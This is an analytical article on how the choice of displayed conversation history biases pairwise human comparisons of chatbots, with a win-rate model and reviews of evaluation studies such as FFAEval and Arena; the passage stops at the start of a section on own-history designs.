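# Whose conversation history do raters see? Context contamination in pairwise comparisons of language models

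## How a comparison of two chatbots gets its conversation history

A pairwise preference study compares two language models by showing a person one reply from each and asking which is better. Researchers rank chatbots this way, and developers use the same kind of judgement to train them. The best-known venue is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website where a visitor types a message and reads answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then votes for the left one, the right one, a tie, or "both are bad", and the site shows the models' names only after the vote.

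If the visitor asks only one question, both models answer the same prompt and no earlier conversation affects the comparison. But some visitors continue, and by the second message the two models have produced different conversations. Anyone who wants a rater to judge the next pair of replies has to choose which conversation to show with them. A study can pick one at random, but the rater then sees the other model's reply after a conversation it wasn't written for, where it sometimes doesn't make sense.

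### What a win rate measures

People can become harder to please while still preferring the same models, which is one reason to compare replies rather than score each one out of five. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

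Comparing two chatbots isn't always better than rating them one at a time. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tried five methods with crowdworkers and found that none was best overall. Rating one chatbot at a time worked well when the two models were similar, for instance when they differed only in size. The advantage of a comparison is that it cancels most of what affects both replies equally, such as a strict rater or a hard question. But it can't cancel something that affects only one reply, as a conversation history easily can.

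The usual summary of the votes is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer a given system's reply. Studies differ in how they count ties. Suppose a chatbot wins 45 comparisons, loses 35 and ties 20. *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (Lee, Lim and Sedoc, 2020) gives two formulas: wins divided by wins plus losses, which makes 56%, and wins divided by all comparisons, which makes 45%. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) counts a tie as half a win, which would make 55%. The choice can matter a good deal when ties are common. In the second study, participants declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, and 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety.

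To get from votes on many pairs to a single ranking, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the site's method, uses the Bradley–Terry model. Each system gets one score, r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of about 0.41 gives 60%. Real votes follow this only roughly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found in 1.8 million Arena votes that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. A more serious problem for conversations is that the equation has no term for the history the rater had read. If a history makes a system lose votes, that system's score falls as though its replies were worse.

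Switching to another statistic would not help. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that any evaluation which reliably ranks more-preferred replies higher is a form of win rate. If the display distorts raters' preferences, it also distorts every measure based on them.

A badly chosen conversation history can also affect training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect triples: a prompt, the reply a person preferred, and the reply that person rejected. They train a second model, the reward model, to score preferred replies above rejected ones, and then adjust the chatbot to write replies that earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation, another prominent method, learns from the same sort of pairs, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) explains. The prompt in a triple may be an entire dialogue, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes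 in its definitions, so somebody has to decide which dialogue to use. If a good reply is paired with a conversation it doesn't answer, the reward model learns to give it a lower score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference data are not ground truth, since a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. A badly chosen history adds an error that comes from the study's designers rather than the labeller.

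### What the system read and what the rater reads

Each *system* being compared is a language model together with its instructions, memory and settings. The *history* is the series of user and assistant turns before the reply being judged. A system's *generation context* is everything in its input when it wrote that reply. The *displayed context* is the history that the rater sees beside the two replies, and the *source system* is the one that wrote the assistant turns in that history.

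Suppose a user asks for a dinner idea, and system A proposes lentils while system B proposes salmon. The user then asks how long it takes to cook, and both systems receive the question. Both give fine answers. A, with lentils in its history, answers "about twenty-five minutes, at a simmer", and B answers "twelve minutes, skin side down".

Suppose the rater sees A's conversation, in which the user asks for a dinner idea, A suggests lentils, and the user asks how long to cook them. The two replies appear below it. A recommends simmering for twenty-five minutes, which suits lentils. B recommends twelve minutes, skin side down, because B had suggested salmon in its own conversation. The rater picks A, and reading more carefully only makes the choice firmer, because B's reply is wrong for the conversation shown. If the rater saw B's conversation instead, the rater would pick B, because A would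 appear to recommend simmering salmon for twenty-five minutes. Either way, the rater does not learn which system gives better cooking times.

On the first turn, both systems receive the user's request and the rater sees that same request, so the generation context and the displayed context are the same. (This assumes neither system has instructions or memories hidden from the rater.) From the second turn on, each system's input includes its own earlier reply. Two models rarely write identical replies, so a single displayed history can usually match at most one system's generation context. A *context mismatch* is any difference between a reply's generation context and the displayed context.

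Many mismatches are harmless. If both systems had proposed salmon in slightly different words, either history would have suited both replies. The history would also have mattered little if the user had changed the subject. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 36.4% of user turns in a sample of real multi-turn chats are largely self-contained, and raters have little use for any history on those turns. *Context contamination* therefore refers only to a change in raters' preferences that comes from whose history the study displays, not from the quality of the replies.

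The choice of conversation history matters more in longer conversations. The early Arena data in *Chatbot Arena* average 1.3 turns per conversation, so most conversations ended after the first exchange. Petrova and colleagues required at least three turns and got a median of six. In a study like theirs, researchers must decide which history to use for most of the replies they collect.

Several other problems have similar names or symptoms. An order effect comes from which reply the rater sees first. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), *LLM judges*, language models that stand in for human raters, chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in 4.2%. Swapping the replies can balance this out, but it doesn't change the history above them. "Contamination" without the word "context" usually means that test items have leaked into a model's training data, which happens before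 any rater is involved. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) describe this weakness in existing benchmarks in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. Huang and colleagues use "context pollution" for a model copying faults from earlier assistant replies, which affects what the model writes rather than how a rater reads it.

### Four ways to supply the history

| Design | What each system receives | What the rater sees | Context mismatch after the first turn? |
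|---|---|---|---|
| Random display | Its own history | One of the two histories, at random, with both replies | Yes, for the system whose history stays hidden |
| Shared history | The same history as the other system | That same history, with both replies | No |
| Own history | Its own history | Two conversations, each with its own reply at the end | No |
| User turns only | Its own history | The user's messages without the assistant's, then both replies | Yes, for both systems |

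Under *random display*, each system supplies the conversation history about half the time, so the dinner question follows lentils in about half of the comparisons and salmon in the rest. Whether this balances the history's effect on the two systems can be calculated.

With a *shared history*, both systems receive the lentil conversation. B also has to answer how long lentils take, the rater can check its answer against A's, and the salmon never comes up. But B is continuing a conversation that contains a suggestion it did not make. A history with assistant turns that the responding system didn't write is an *off-policy history*, and B might answer differently after one.

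Studies have taken the shared history from different sources. Lee and colleagues took three-turn snippets from human conversations written for learners of English and put two systems' replies after each. Subasic and colleagues hired professional script writers to write whole dialogues, had models supply the next turn at every point, and showed annotators the history with the writer's next turn and a model's attempt. Neither study used history written by the systems being tested. Smith and colleagues built the history live. A crowdworker chatted for six turns, choosing between two replies each time, and the chosen reply became part of the conversation that both systems continued. Both systems therefore share the same history, but the one that wins more often writes more of it.

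*Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) points out that when systems are compared on human-written histories, they never have to continue a conversation that includes their own earlier replies. The comparison may therefore miss that a system repeats itself or contradicts what it said three turns ago.

The *own history* design keeps that test. Petrova and colleagues sent every message a participant typed to both models at once, and the participant then compared the two models. Only the user's side of the two conversations is identical, although they describe the models as handling identical conversational contexts. The assistant's side differs as soon as one model has suggested lentils and the other salmon. The rater sees each reply in the conversation it belongs to, but has to read two conversations and write messages that work in both. "How long does it take to cook?" works in both, but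 "Can I leave out the cumin?" probably doesn't.

Showing *user turns only* removes the source system. The rater reads a request for dinner, a question about cooking time, and then two answers about different dishes. Neither answer looks wrong, but the rater can't check them because the history no longer shows what is being cooked. Context contamination in the strict sense can't arise, since no system's history is shown. The mismatch now affects both systems, though not necessarily equally, because a reply that names its dish is easier to understand without the missing turns than one that says "it".

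Huang and colleagues wrote three versions of the instructions for their LLM judge, which differ in the conversation history the judge sees. In their main experiment, the judge sees the logged conversation, with the assistant replies from the original data. In another version, it sees each reply's own history. In the third, it sees only the user's messages, because they worried that earlier assistant replies might distract the judge as well as the model.

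A single platform can also switch designs partway through a chat. On Arena, the same two models answer follow-up questions until the visitor votes, and then new models replace them, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that after a vote for one side, both new models receive the winning reply as context, so they share a history that neither wrote. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each receives the previous reply from its own side of the screen. For example, if a visitor voted for the salmon, both new models would continue from the salmon reply, but after a tie, one would continue from the lentil reply and the other from the salmon reply.

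## The case for showing one system's history, picked at random

No published study appears to argue at any length for random display, where chance decides which system's conversation the rater reads, so the case for it has to rest on the general reasoning behind randomised experiments.

### What the design gets right

Showing one system's history saves time because the rater has only one conversation to read. In *G-Long* (2026), a paper on chatbots that remember earlier conversations, annotators read four past sessions and then compared candidate replies for a fifth. Each item averaged 51 turns and took 15 to 20 minutes, and the researchers settled for about 50 items per pair of systems. If there had been a separate version of those sessions for each system, annotators would have had nearly twice as much to read. Some conversations are too long to read in full even once. The annotators in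 *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), who rated the quality of very long dialogues, read the first 25 turns and then only parts of the rest.

Picking the history at random also keeps one system from always supplying it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a chat application where people talk to a model of their choice and are sometimes asked to compare two replies, one from that model and one from another, with both names hidden. If having written the earlier replies gives a model an advantage, the model the user chose has it in every comparison, whereas a random draw would give it to each model half the time.

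Raters can also stay blind to which company made each system, because they see one conversation and two unlabelled replies. Loyalty to a company therefore can't easily affect their votes. A rater who reads two long conversations sees much more of each system's habits and may guess who made it.

Finally, with random display, each reply is one that the system would really have given, because no system continues a rival's conversation. A shared history can change what a system writes. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, took five long role-playing conversations and rewrote the character's lines in two ways, one vivid and specific, the other flat and repetitive. The user's messages and the events of the story stayed the same. Four models then continued both versions, and an LLM judge scored the replies out of five. The replies averaged 4.64 after the vivid lines and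 4.30 after the flat ones.

But the user's messages still have to make sense in both conversations, as in the own history design. If the user asks about leaving out the cumin and B never mentioned cumin, B's reply is real but answers a message that nobody would have sent it.

### Randomising the order is not the same thing

Pairwise studies routinely randomise which reply comes first, and choosing at random which system's history to show is a similar step. Recent papers describe randomising reply order in their appendices and use it with several kinds of history. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing advertisements in chatbot replies, showed 12 annotators one conversation and two versions of the next reply, in random left-right order. *PATS* (2026) had 120 teachers read two complete tutoring dialogues, in random order "to control for presentation bias". *EthicMind* (2026) also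 used pairs of complete dialogues. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) had five annotators with counselling experience judge both single replies to a given dialogue and complete dialogues. None of these studies picked one system's history at random and put a reply from another conversation under it.

*Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of whether response time sways votes on chatbot answers, randomizes which answer goes on the left, "so the two sides are symmetric". A voter may still favor the left side, but neither model benefits from this more often than the other.

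Randomising the order of the replies makes a bias towards one position visible, but doesn't remove it. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) showed crowdworkers two replies in random order at each turn of a live chat. The workers accepted the first reply 55% of the time and the second 49%. (The total exceeds 100% because workers could accept both in some versions of the task.) In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second reply almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging replies in random order, chose it more than 60% of the time. Because the order was random, the replies in the two positions were equally good on average, so the excess over 50% had to come from the position.

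Liu and colleagues also come closest to choosing the history at random. In one version of their task, a worker could accept both replies or neither, and the software then picked one of the two at random to continue the conversation. This happened in 14% to 20% of turns, depending on the pair of models. The researchers checked whether a model whose reply had just entered the conversation did better on the next turn, and found no consistent advantage.

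The two models in this study were continuing the same conversation, so the result may support random display less than it appears to. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that models can adapt to the previous turn, whoever wrote it. Under random display, the system whose history is hidden can't adapt in this way, because it never receives the conversation that the rater reads.

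### What a mismatch does to the win rate

A small model shows what the coin toss can and can't balance. Suppose raters would prefer A's reply 60% of the time if they read each reply after its own history, and call this the true win rate. (Someone who prefers a shared history would define the truth differently, but random display has each system write from its own history, so this is the natural standard for it.)

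Let d be the log-odds that A wins when each reply follows its own history, meaning the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. If A wins 60% of the time, d is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The curve used in the Bradley–Terry model, s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts log-odds back into a win rate.

Now add the mismatch. When the rater sees A's history, B's reply is out of place and B loses a in log-odds. When the rater sees B's history, A's reply is out of place and A loses b. A's win rate is therefore s(d + a) under A's history and s(d − b) under B's. If each history appears half the time, the study's result is the average:

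reported win rate = ½ [ s(d + a) + s(d − b) ]

A penalty of 1 would turn an even contest into a 73% to 27% split, and a penalty of 2 would make it 88% to 12%. The penalties in this table are illustrative and don't come from any study. The true win rate is 60% in every row.

| B's penalty under A's history (a) | A's penalty under B's history (b) | A's win rate, A's history shown | A's win rate, B's history shown | Reported win rate for A |
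|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 36% | 58% |
| 2 | 2 | 92% | 17% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 71% | 17% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 92% | 48% | 70% |

With equal penalties, random display achieves most of what its defenders hope, since A still comes out ahead, though by a smaller margin. At a penalty of 2, the history determines so many of the votes that the quality of the replies has little effect on the result.

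This shrinkage costs money even when the ranking is right, because smaller differences take more comparisons to detect. Liu and colleagues calculate that a forced choice between two models needs 196 judged turns for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. That is about the number needed to tell 60% from 50%. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so telling 54% from 50% takes more than 1,000 turns. A researcher who chose random display to reduce the amount of reading could have to pay for five times as many comparisons.

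Another problem in small studies is that a fair coin may split the conversations unevenly. With 25 conversations, chance produces a split of 15 to 10 or worse about two times in five. If both penalties are 2, A's expected win rate is 62% when A's history appears in 15 of the 25 conversations and 47% when B's does. A researcher can prevent most of this imbalance by assigning each history to half of the conversations instead of tossing a coin for each one.

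Unequal penalties are worse, and balancing the draw doesn't help with them. In the fourth row, the penalty for continuing the other system's history is only 0.5 for B but 2 for A. A wins 71% of comparisons under its own history and 17% under B's, so it averages 44% and loses overall despite being the better system. The last row swaps the penalties, which makes A's lead look twice as large as it is.

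The point at which the winner changes has a simple form. A's reported win rate drops below 50% when s(d + a) + s(d − b) is less than 1. Because 1 − s(x) equals s(−x), that is the same as s(d + a) < s(b − d). The curve always rises, so this means d + a < b − d, or:

b − a > 2d

The better system loses if its penalty exceeds its rival's by more than twice its true lead. That gap must exceed 2.2 if the true win rate is 75%, 0.81 if it is 60%, and only 0.16 if it is 52%. The wrong system can therefore most easily win in close contests, which are the ones people run large studies to settle. If the systems are equally good, any difference in penalties makes one look better. With a at 0.5 and b at 2, for example, A would get only 37% of the votes.

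Real penalties vary from turn to turn, and some turns have none. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of user turns are largely self-contained. As a rough illustration, if the fourth row's penalties applied only to the other 63.6%, A's reported win rate would rise to 50%, and the study would find no difference between the systems even though A is better.

The same equation explains why randomising works so well for the order of replies. A preference for the first position is also a bonus that each system gets half the time, but it is usually small and, because it depends on position, about the same size for both systems. The six-point gap that Liu and colleagues found corresponds to a bonus of roughly 0.12 in log-odds. With that bonus, a true win rate of 60% is still measured as 60.0%. A mismatch penalty depends on what the reply contains, so there's no reason to expect it to be the same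 size for both systems.

### Why generic replies tend to gain

Suppose a user asks two systems, A and B, to suggest a city for a weekend away. A suggests Lisbon, B suggests Prague, and the user then asks both what to pack. A answers, "Shoes with good grip, because the tiled pavements in Alfama are steep and get slippery in the rain." B answers, "Comfortable shoes, layers, an umbrella and a phone charger."

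If raters saw each reply after its own conversation, many would prefer A's, because it tells the user something particular about the trip. Under the Lisbon conversation, B's list is a bit dull, but nothing in it is wrong. Under the Prague conversation, A's reply gives advice about a neighbourhood in another country. So B's penalty is small and A's is large, as in the fourth row of the table. The same detail that made A's reply better causes its large penalty.

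A reply can also depend on its own history by referring to "the second option", correcting a mistake from two turns ago, or editing a function that the system wrote earlier. A good assistant should do these things in a long conversation, but each can look like an error when raters see another system's history. This is much less likely to happen to a system that always gives free-standing advice, so random display tends to favour generic systems. If developers train on the votes, the reward model may learn to prefer replies that could follow any conversation.

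People seem to penalize replies that don't fit the conversation. Smith and colleagues compared a chatbot tuned on dialogue with a model of the same size that was trained on Reddit posts without this tuning, so its replies generally made less sense in context. Crowdworkers choosing between replies in the middle of a chat preferred the tuned model 82% of the time after the first turn, while others comparing complete conversations preferred it 70% of the time. When the question was which model sounded more human, the tuned model's share fell from 84% to 54%. The researchers suspect that nonsensical replies are more obvious to someone in the conversation than to someone reading it afterwards.

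In log-odds, 82% is about 1.5, so the penalties in the table aren't outlandish. But that 1.5 includes every difference between the two models, not just how well their replies fit, and it comes from raters who were chatting themselves. Raters who only read a transcript might notice a mismatch less often, which would make the penalties smaller. In Smith and colleagues' study, the untuned model had lost track of the conversation. Under random display, a reply can look just as bad because it was written for a different history, and the rater can't tell which has happened.

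One could warn raters that a reply may come from another conversation and ask them to make allowances. I doubt this would fix the design, because a rater who doesn't know that A suggested Lisbon can't tell whether its advice about pavements is good, but can judge B's packing list without making any allowances.

The advantage of generic replies isn't universal, and Zhu and colleagues have a counter-example. They kept the replies that the four models had written after the vivid and the flat lines, then swapped the histories that the LLM judge saw. Both sets of replies scored lower under the other history, but not by the same amount:

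| Replies | Score under their own history | Score under the other history | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written after the vivid lines | 4.64 | 4.50 | 0.14 |
| Written after the flat lines | 4.30 | 3.85 | 0.45 |

Here the weaker, flatter replies lost more. The gap between the two sets was 0.33 points when each followed its own history, but 0.49 when averaged over both histories. Showing one history at random would have exaggerated the difference, as in the last row of the earlier table. Zhu and colleagues think the sharper contrast made the flat replies look worse after vivid lines.

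The two histories in this experiment contained the same facts and events, so a detailed reply had nothing to contradict. In the packing example, the histories disagree about the city, so a detailed reply is more likely to contradict the one shown. Which system gains probably depends on how much the two conversations differ in content. The experiment used an LLM judge that scored replies one at a time, so it can't show how large the effect would be when people choose between two replies. It does show that the penalties can be unequal even when the facts match.

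Changing the context can also change which model wins. *Contextualized Evaluations* added invented background to vague questions, such as the user's level of expertise, and found that showing it to evaluators could reverse the ranking of two models. That background was relevant to the questions. A history from the wrong conversation could presumably also reverse a ranking, but with less justification.

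Random display is safest when both systems are about equally specific, as two versions of one model might be. The penalties should then be similar, and the study will usually rank the systems correctly if it collects enough votes. When the systems have different styles, random selection ensures only that the choice of history doesn't depend on the question or the rater, so A's history won't tend to appear more often with hard questions or strict raters. Any comparison after the first turn can still include a reply that doesn't fit the history shown, and collecting more votes will make the 44% estimate more precise without removing that effect.

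Random assignment is more useful when researchers compare the conditions instead of only averaging them. *Worth the Wait?* recorded which answers were replays of stored text, so it could estimate how much replaying changed an answer's chance of winning. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues that the choice of history "is part of the experimental treatment and must be documented". For random display, that means recording whose history each rater saw and publishing the win rate under each history. Researchers can then also estimate the penalties. A reader will know something is wrong from win rates of 71% and 17%, but not from their average of 44%, which looks like an ordinary result.

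## The case for giving every system the same history

Researchers who use a shared history usually defend it as fairer. If each system has its own history, a rater may choose a reply because of the conversation before it rather than the reply itself.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GLM-Dialog*, built an evaluation website where six Chinese chatbots answered every message a user wrote, and the user carried on from the reply they liked best. The researchers gave all six the same history "in order to compare their responses fairly". They also expected this to reduce the bias that arises when people hold a different conversation with each system, and to save money because one conversation yields replies from all six.

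Ma, Yao and colleagues, all of whom had worked on GLM-Dialog, turned the idea into a general method in *FFAEVAL* (2023) and tested it against several other methods. Their paper also contains the clearest argument against separate histories.

### How FFAEval works

A user writes a message, and every system receives it. The software shuffles the replies, removes anything that would identify a system, and shows them all at once. The user picks one, and the system that wrote it gets a point. The software then adds that reply to the history and drops the others. When the user writes again, every system receives the same text, which contains the user's messages and the winning replies in order.

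The user can stop at any time, and each system's points then determine its rank for that conversation. TrueSkill, a rating algorithm that Microsoft researchers designed for multiplayer games, uses these rankings to update an estimate of each system's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. The published score is the estimate minus three times the uncertainty, so a system can't reach the top after a few lucky conversations.

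The paper illustrates the problem with a user who asks, "Who is your favorite singer?" One system prefers Japanese pop singers, another names Michael Jackson, and another has no favourite. The user picks the second reply and asks why the system loves Michael Jackson. With separate histories, this question fits only one of the three conversations. The other two systems are likely to give a confused answer and lose the turn, and they then start the next turn with an even stranger history. Ma and colleagues call this *cascading bias*.

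Cascading bias is different from context contamination, though one study can suffer from both. In the dinner example, the user's question fits both conversations, and the problem arises only when a rater reads one answer under the wrong history. In the singer example, the problem arises earlier, when two of the systems receive a message that doesn't fit their conversations, so their replies may really be worse. A shared history prevents both problems because the message fits every system's history and the rater sees that same history.

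### Does the shared history explain the results?

Ma and colleagues recruited 20 undergraduates to evaluate five English and five Chinese chatbots. To set a standard, people chatted with each system separately, and three annotators gave each conversation an overall score. The researchers then checked how closely several methods reproduced those scores, including a vote in the style of Chatbot Arena and preference ranking, in which annotators rank several replies to one fixed context without holding a conversation.

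| Method | Correlation with the scores, English | Correlation with the scores, Chinese | Pairs in the wrong order, English | Pairs in the wrong order, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFAEval | 97.7% | 98.6% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| FFAEval with separate histories | not tested | 87.8% | not tested | 2 of 10 |
| Arena-style vote | 55.0% | 83.5% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Preference ranking | 84.2% | 77.1% | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

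The correlations are Pearson coefficients, and 100% means the two sets of scores lie on a straight line. Five systems make ten pairs, and the last two columns show how many of those pairs each method put in the wrong order, calculated from the paper's rank correlations.

The 42.7-point gap in English may not be due to shared histories alone, because the two methods differ in other ways. FFAEval compares five systems at once and takes a vote on every turn, while the Arena-style method compares two and takes one vote per conversation. The Arena-style method also used Elo, a chess rating system whose results depend on the order of the matches. Chatbot Arena has since adopted the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes together, so the order no longer matters there. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to the free-for-all format and its insensitivity to match order, and don't mention the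 history. Preference ranking also gives every system the same context, and it beat the Arena-style method in English but did worse in Chinese.

One of their experiments changed only the history. Annotators evaluated the Chinese systems with FFAEval again, but each system kept its own conversation. The correlation fell from 98.6% to 87.8%, which is about 11 of the 15 points between FFAEval and the Arena-style vote in Chinese. The history therefore probably matters, but five systems are too few to say how much, since the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 87.8% runs from about zero to 99%. The researchers didn't repeat this experiment in English, where the gap between FFAEval and the Arena-style vote was much wider.

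The paper's other evidence for cascading bias is that the chatbot a user picked first was significantly more likely to win later turns (p = 0.0016). But better chatbots should win more often in the first turn and later ones even without bias. The paper reports the test in one sentence, with no mention of whether it controls for chatbot quality. A cleaner test would randomly choose which first reply the user answers, then check whether the system that wrote it does better afterwards.

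The reference scores came from separate conversations, and FFAEval reproduced their ranking exactly in both languages. So the experiment doesn't show that separate histories are misleading in themselves. In the scored conversations, each person was talking to one system and could respond to what it had written. The difficulty seems to come from sending one person's messages to several conversations at once.

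FFAEval also took less total time. Annotators needed about 250 minutes to judge 2,000 English replies, against 665 with the Arena-style vote. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to having only one conversation to follow. But FFAEval gets five replies from each message and the Arena-style vote gets two, so annotators spent nearly the same time on each message, about 38 seconds with FFAEval and 40 with the Arena-style vote. In Chinese, FFAEval was slower per message, at 45 seconds against 30. Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from comparing more systems on each message, and it would largely disappear in a study of only two systems.

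These chatbots are also old, ranging from about 90 million to 11 billion parameters, and none would be competitive now. Better models may be less confused by a message that doesn't fit their history, but they may still lose the turn. A current model that had chosen Japanese pop singers would probably point out that it never mentioned Michael Jackson. That is a sensible answer to the message it received, but a user who wants to hear about Michael Jackson would still pick another reply.

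### Who writes the shared history?

In FFAEval, the winning reply continues the conversation. Developers usually do the same when they collect preferences on every turn, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). This method requires live models and a person who both writes the messages and judges the replies. The textbook notes that people who do both may reward replies that flatter their own prompts.

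In Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, 20 annotators made 10,000 choices among six chatbots. As in Smith and colleagues' study, the system that won most often also wrote the largest share of the history, and here that system was the researchers' own model. If a system continues its own words more easily than another system's, the researchers' model benefited most.

The imbalance can be greater when a comparison interrupts an ordinary chat, as now happens on several platforms. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) describes comparisons inside everyday apps, and Arena (2026) was experimenting in February with occasional battles during a chat with a single model. In the chat application from Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the winning reply stays in the conversation, and after a tie the reply from the user's current model stays. Scale AI allows for any advantage of already being in the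 conversation by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = r_A − r_B + g × f

The variable f records which model the user was already talking to (for instance, 1 for A and −1 for B). The coefficient g is the size of that model's advantage, which Scale AI estimates from the votes. If g were 0.2, the current model would win 55% of comparisons against an equally good model. Scale AI doesn't publish its estimate, which would be hard to interpret because users choose their current model and may choose one that suits their questions.

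Scale AI examined whether the live setting explained the surprisingly low rank of OpenAI's GPT-5. For a follow-up post, *SEAL Showdown*, annotators wrote prompts to compare GPT-5 with other models. GPT-5 still lost most of its comparisons with 11 of 12 opponents. The live setting therefore probably wasn't the main cause, but the annotators and prompts also changed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the history.

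Liu and colleagues made the history depend less on which model won. In SATA-Random (short for "select all that apply"), the version of their task described above, chance settled ties. In SATA-User, a worker who accepted neither reply wrote a better one, and the conversation continued from that. The results were almost the same, with the strongest model leading its three rivals by 10, 6 and 12 percentage points in SATA-Random and by 12, 6 and 12 in SATA-User.

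Close agreement was likely, though, because the rules differ only when a worker rejects both replies, which happened in 3% to 9% of turns. The researchers checked 33 of the replies that workers wrote and judged 55% to be better than what the systems had offered, but some workers seem to have accepted poor replies to avoid writing their own.

When workers had to choose one reply and the conversation always continued from it, the same model led by 22 to 24 points. Liu and colleagues suspect that this method exaggerates differences, because workers must pick a winner even between equally good replies. The voting method and the history rule changed together, so the extra points aren't evidence that winners benefit from having their replies in the history. Ma and colleagues also let users pick several replies, one of which was chosen at random to enter the history. This left the English ranking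 unchanged and lowered the correlation only from 97.7% to 94.6%.

A study can avoid choosing which competitor writes the history by taking it from another source. *HEART* (2026) used 300 conversations in which one person seeks emotional support and another provides it. Most came from an existing collection of chats between crowdworkers. For 20 of them, the researchers had a language model make the seeker angrier or more resistant while keeping the supporter's earlier messages the same. Three people and 16 language models each wrote the next supporter message for every conversation, and human raters compared the messages without knowing who had written them. In comparisons between a person and a model, the raters preferred the model 46.8% of the time and the person 35.8%, and the rest were ties.

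The study also included the messages that the original supporters had sent at the same point. These came last of the 18 entries on the leaderboard, with LLM judges preferring them in only 11.2% of comparisons, even though they were the only entries that continued their writer's own side of the conversation and so should have fitted it best. Having written the history evidently didn't help enough to make up for weaker replies. A small benefit may have been hidden, because the original supporters hadn't received the instructions on tone and length given to the people and models that wrote new messages.

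Fixed histories are practical for large studies. Raters don't have to hold the conversations, and researchers can add a new model later without collecting new histories. They can also include deliberately good and bad replies to check the raters. Subasic and colleagues, who used scripted dialogues, added a reworded version of the script's next turn and a random reply. The human annotators rated the reworded turns highest and the random replies lowest, so they were clearly paying attention to whether a reply fitted the conversation.

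*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared history for only part of its evaluation. It tests 22 configurations of recent models on Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns, scored by LLM judges and automatic checks. Two of its six task types fix the assistant's earlier replies. In one of these, the user refers to something from at least 20 turns earlier as "it", so every model needs the same conversation for the question to have one correct answer. In the other four types, each model keeps its own replies, which the researchers consider more realistic but more expensive. With three runs of each configuration, a task with 40 user messages takes 2,640 replies if every model writes its own history, but only 66, one per run, if they all share one.

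### What a shared history leaves out

When the winning reply continues the conversation, the winner's style and choice of topic carry over into the next turn. Suppose five systems compete, the strongest wins 40% of turns and the weakest wins 10%. If turns are independent, then after five turns there is about an 8% chance that the history contains nothing by the strongest system, and a 59% chance that it contains nothing by the weakest. The weakest system therefore mostly continues other systems' conversations, while the strongest often continues its own. Liu and colleagues found no sign that winning one turn helped a model win the next, but they tested four closely related versions of GPT-2. Systems with very different styles might have more trouble continuing each other's conversations.

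The systems also have to stay consistent with statements they never made. In the singer example, one system's first answer was that it had no favourite. On the next turn, its history contains a statement that it likes Michael Jackson, and it has to explain why. The rater can't penalise the inconsistency, because the system's first answer is no longer in the history. Experiments on off-policy histories could test whether a system also writes differently after another system's words.

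A shared history can hide other faults that develop from a system's own replies. Zhang and colleagues also had their chatbots talk to themselves, and GLM-130B repeated its own words so persistently that they left out its results. That habit would be less visible in a history written mostly by other chatbots. In a more recent example, Ye and colleagues tested models on tasks where the user kept revising figures such as prices. Gemini 3.1 Pro's earlier replies contained outdated values, and the model later returned to a price the user had replaced. It scored 53.8% on these tasks, against 84.9% for GPT-5.5. If the researchers had supplied a history with correct prices throughout, Gemini would have had fewer outdated values to copy.

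Comparisons that use a shared history also don't measure how well a system can steer a conversation. Suppose a user asks for a dinner idea, and one system asks about allergies while another suggests lentils. If the user picks the lentils, the question about allergies is left out of the shared history, and nobody learns whether it would have led to a better dinner. FFAEval gives a system some chance to steer, but only after it wins a turn. In *HEART*, each person or model writes just one message and the seeker never answers. The paper acknowledges that a slightly awkward reply might do more to change how someone thinks or behaves than one that sounds empathic. Testing this would require continuing the conversation from each reply, and the histories would then differ.

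## The case for letting each system keep its own history

Researchers who favour letting each system keep its own history think a comparison should cover the whole conversation, since a system's earlier replies are part of what its user gets. They therefore want raters to read each reply after the conversation that led to it. For example, a chatbot asked for a dinner idea may make a better suggestion if it first asks about allergies, and raters should see that benefit as well as the problem caused if it forgets the user's allergy three turns later.

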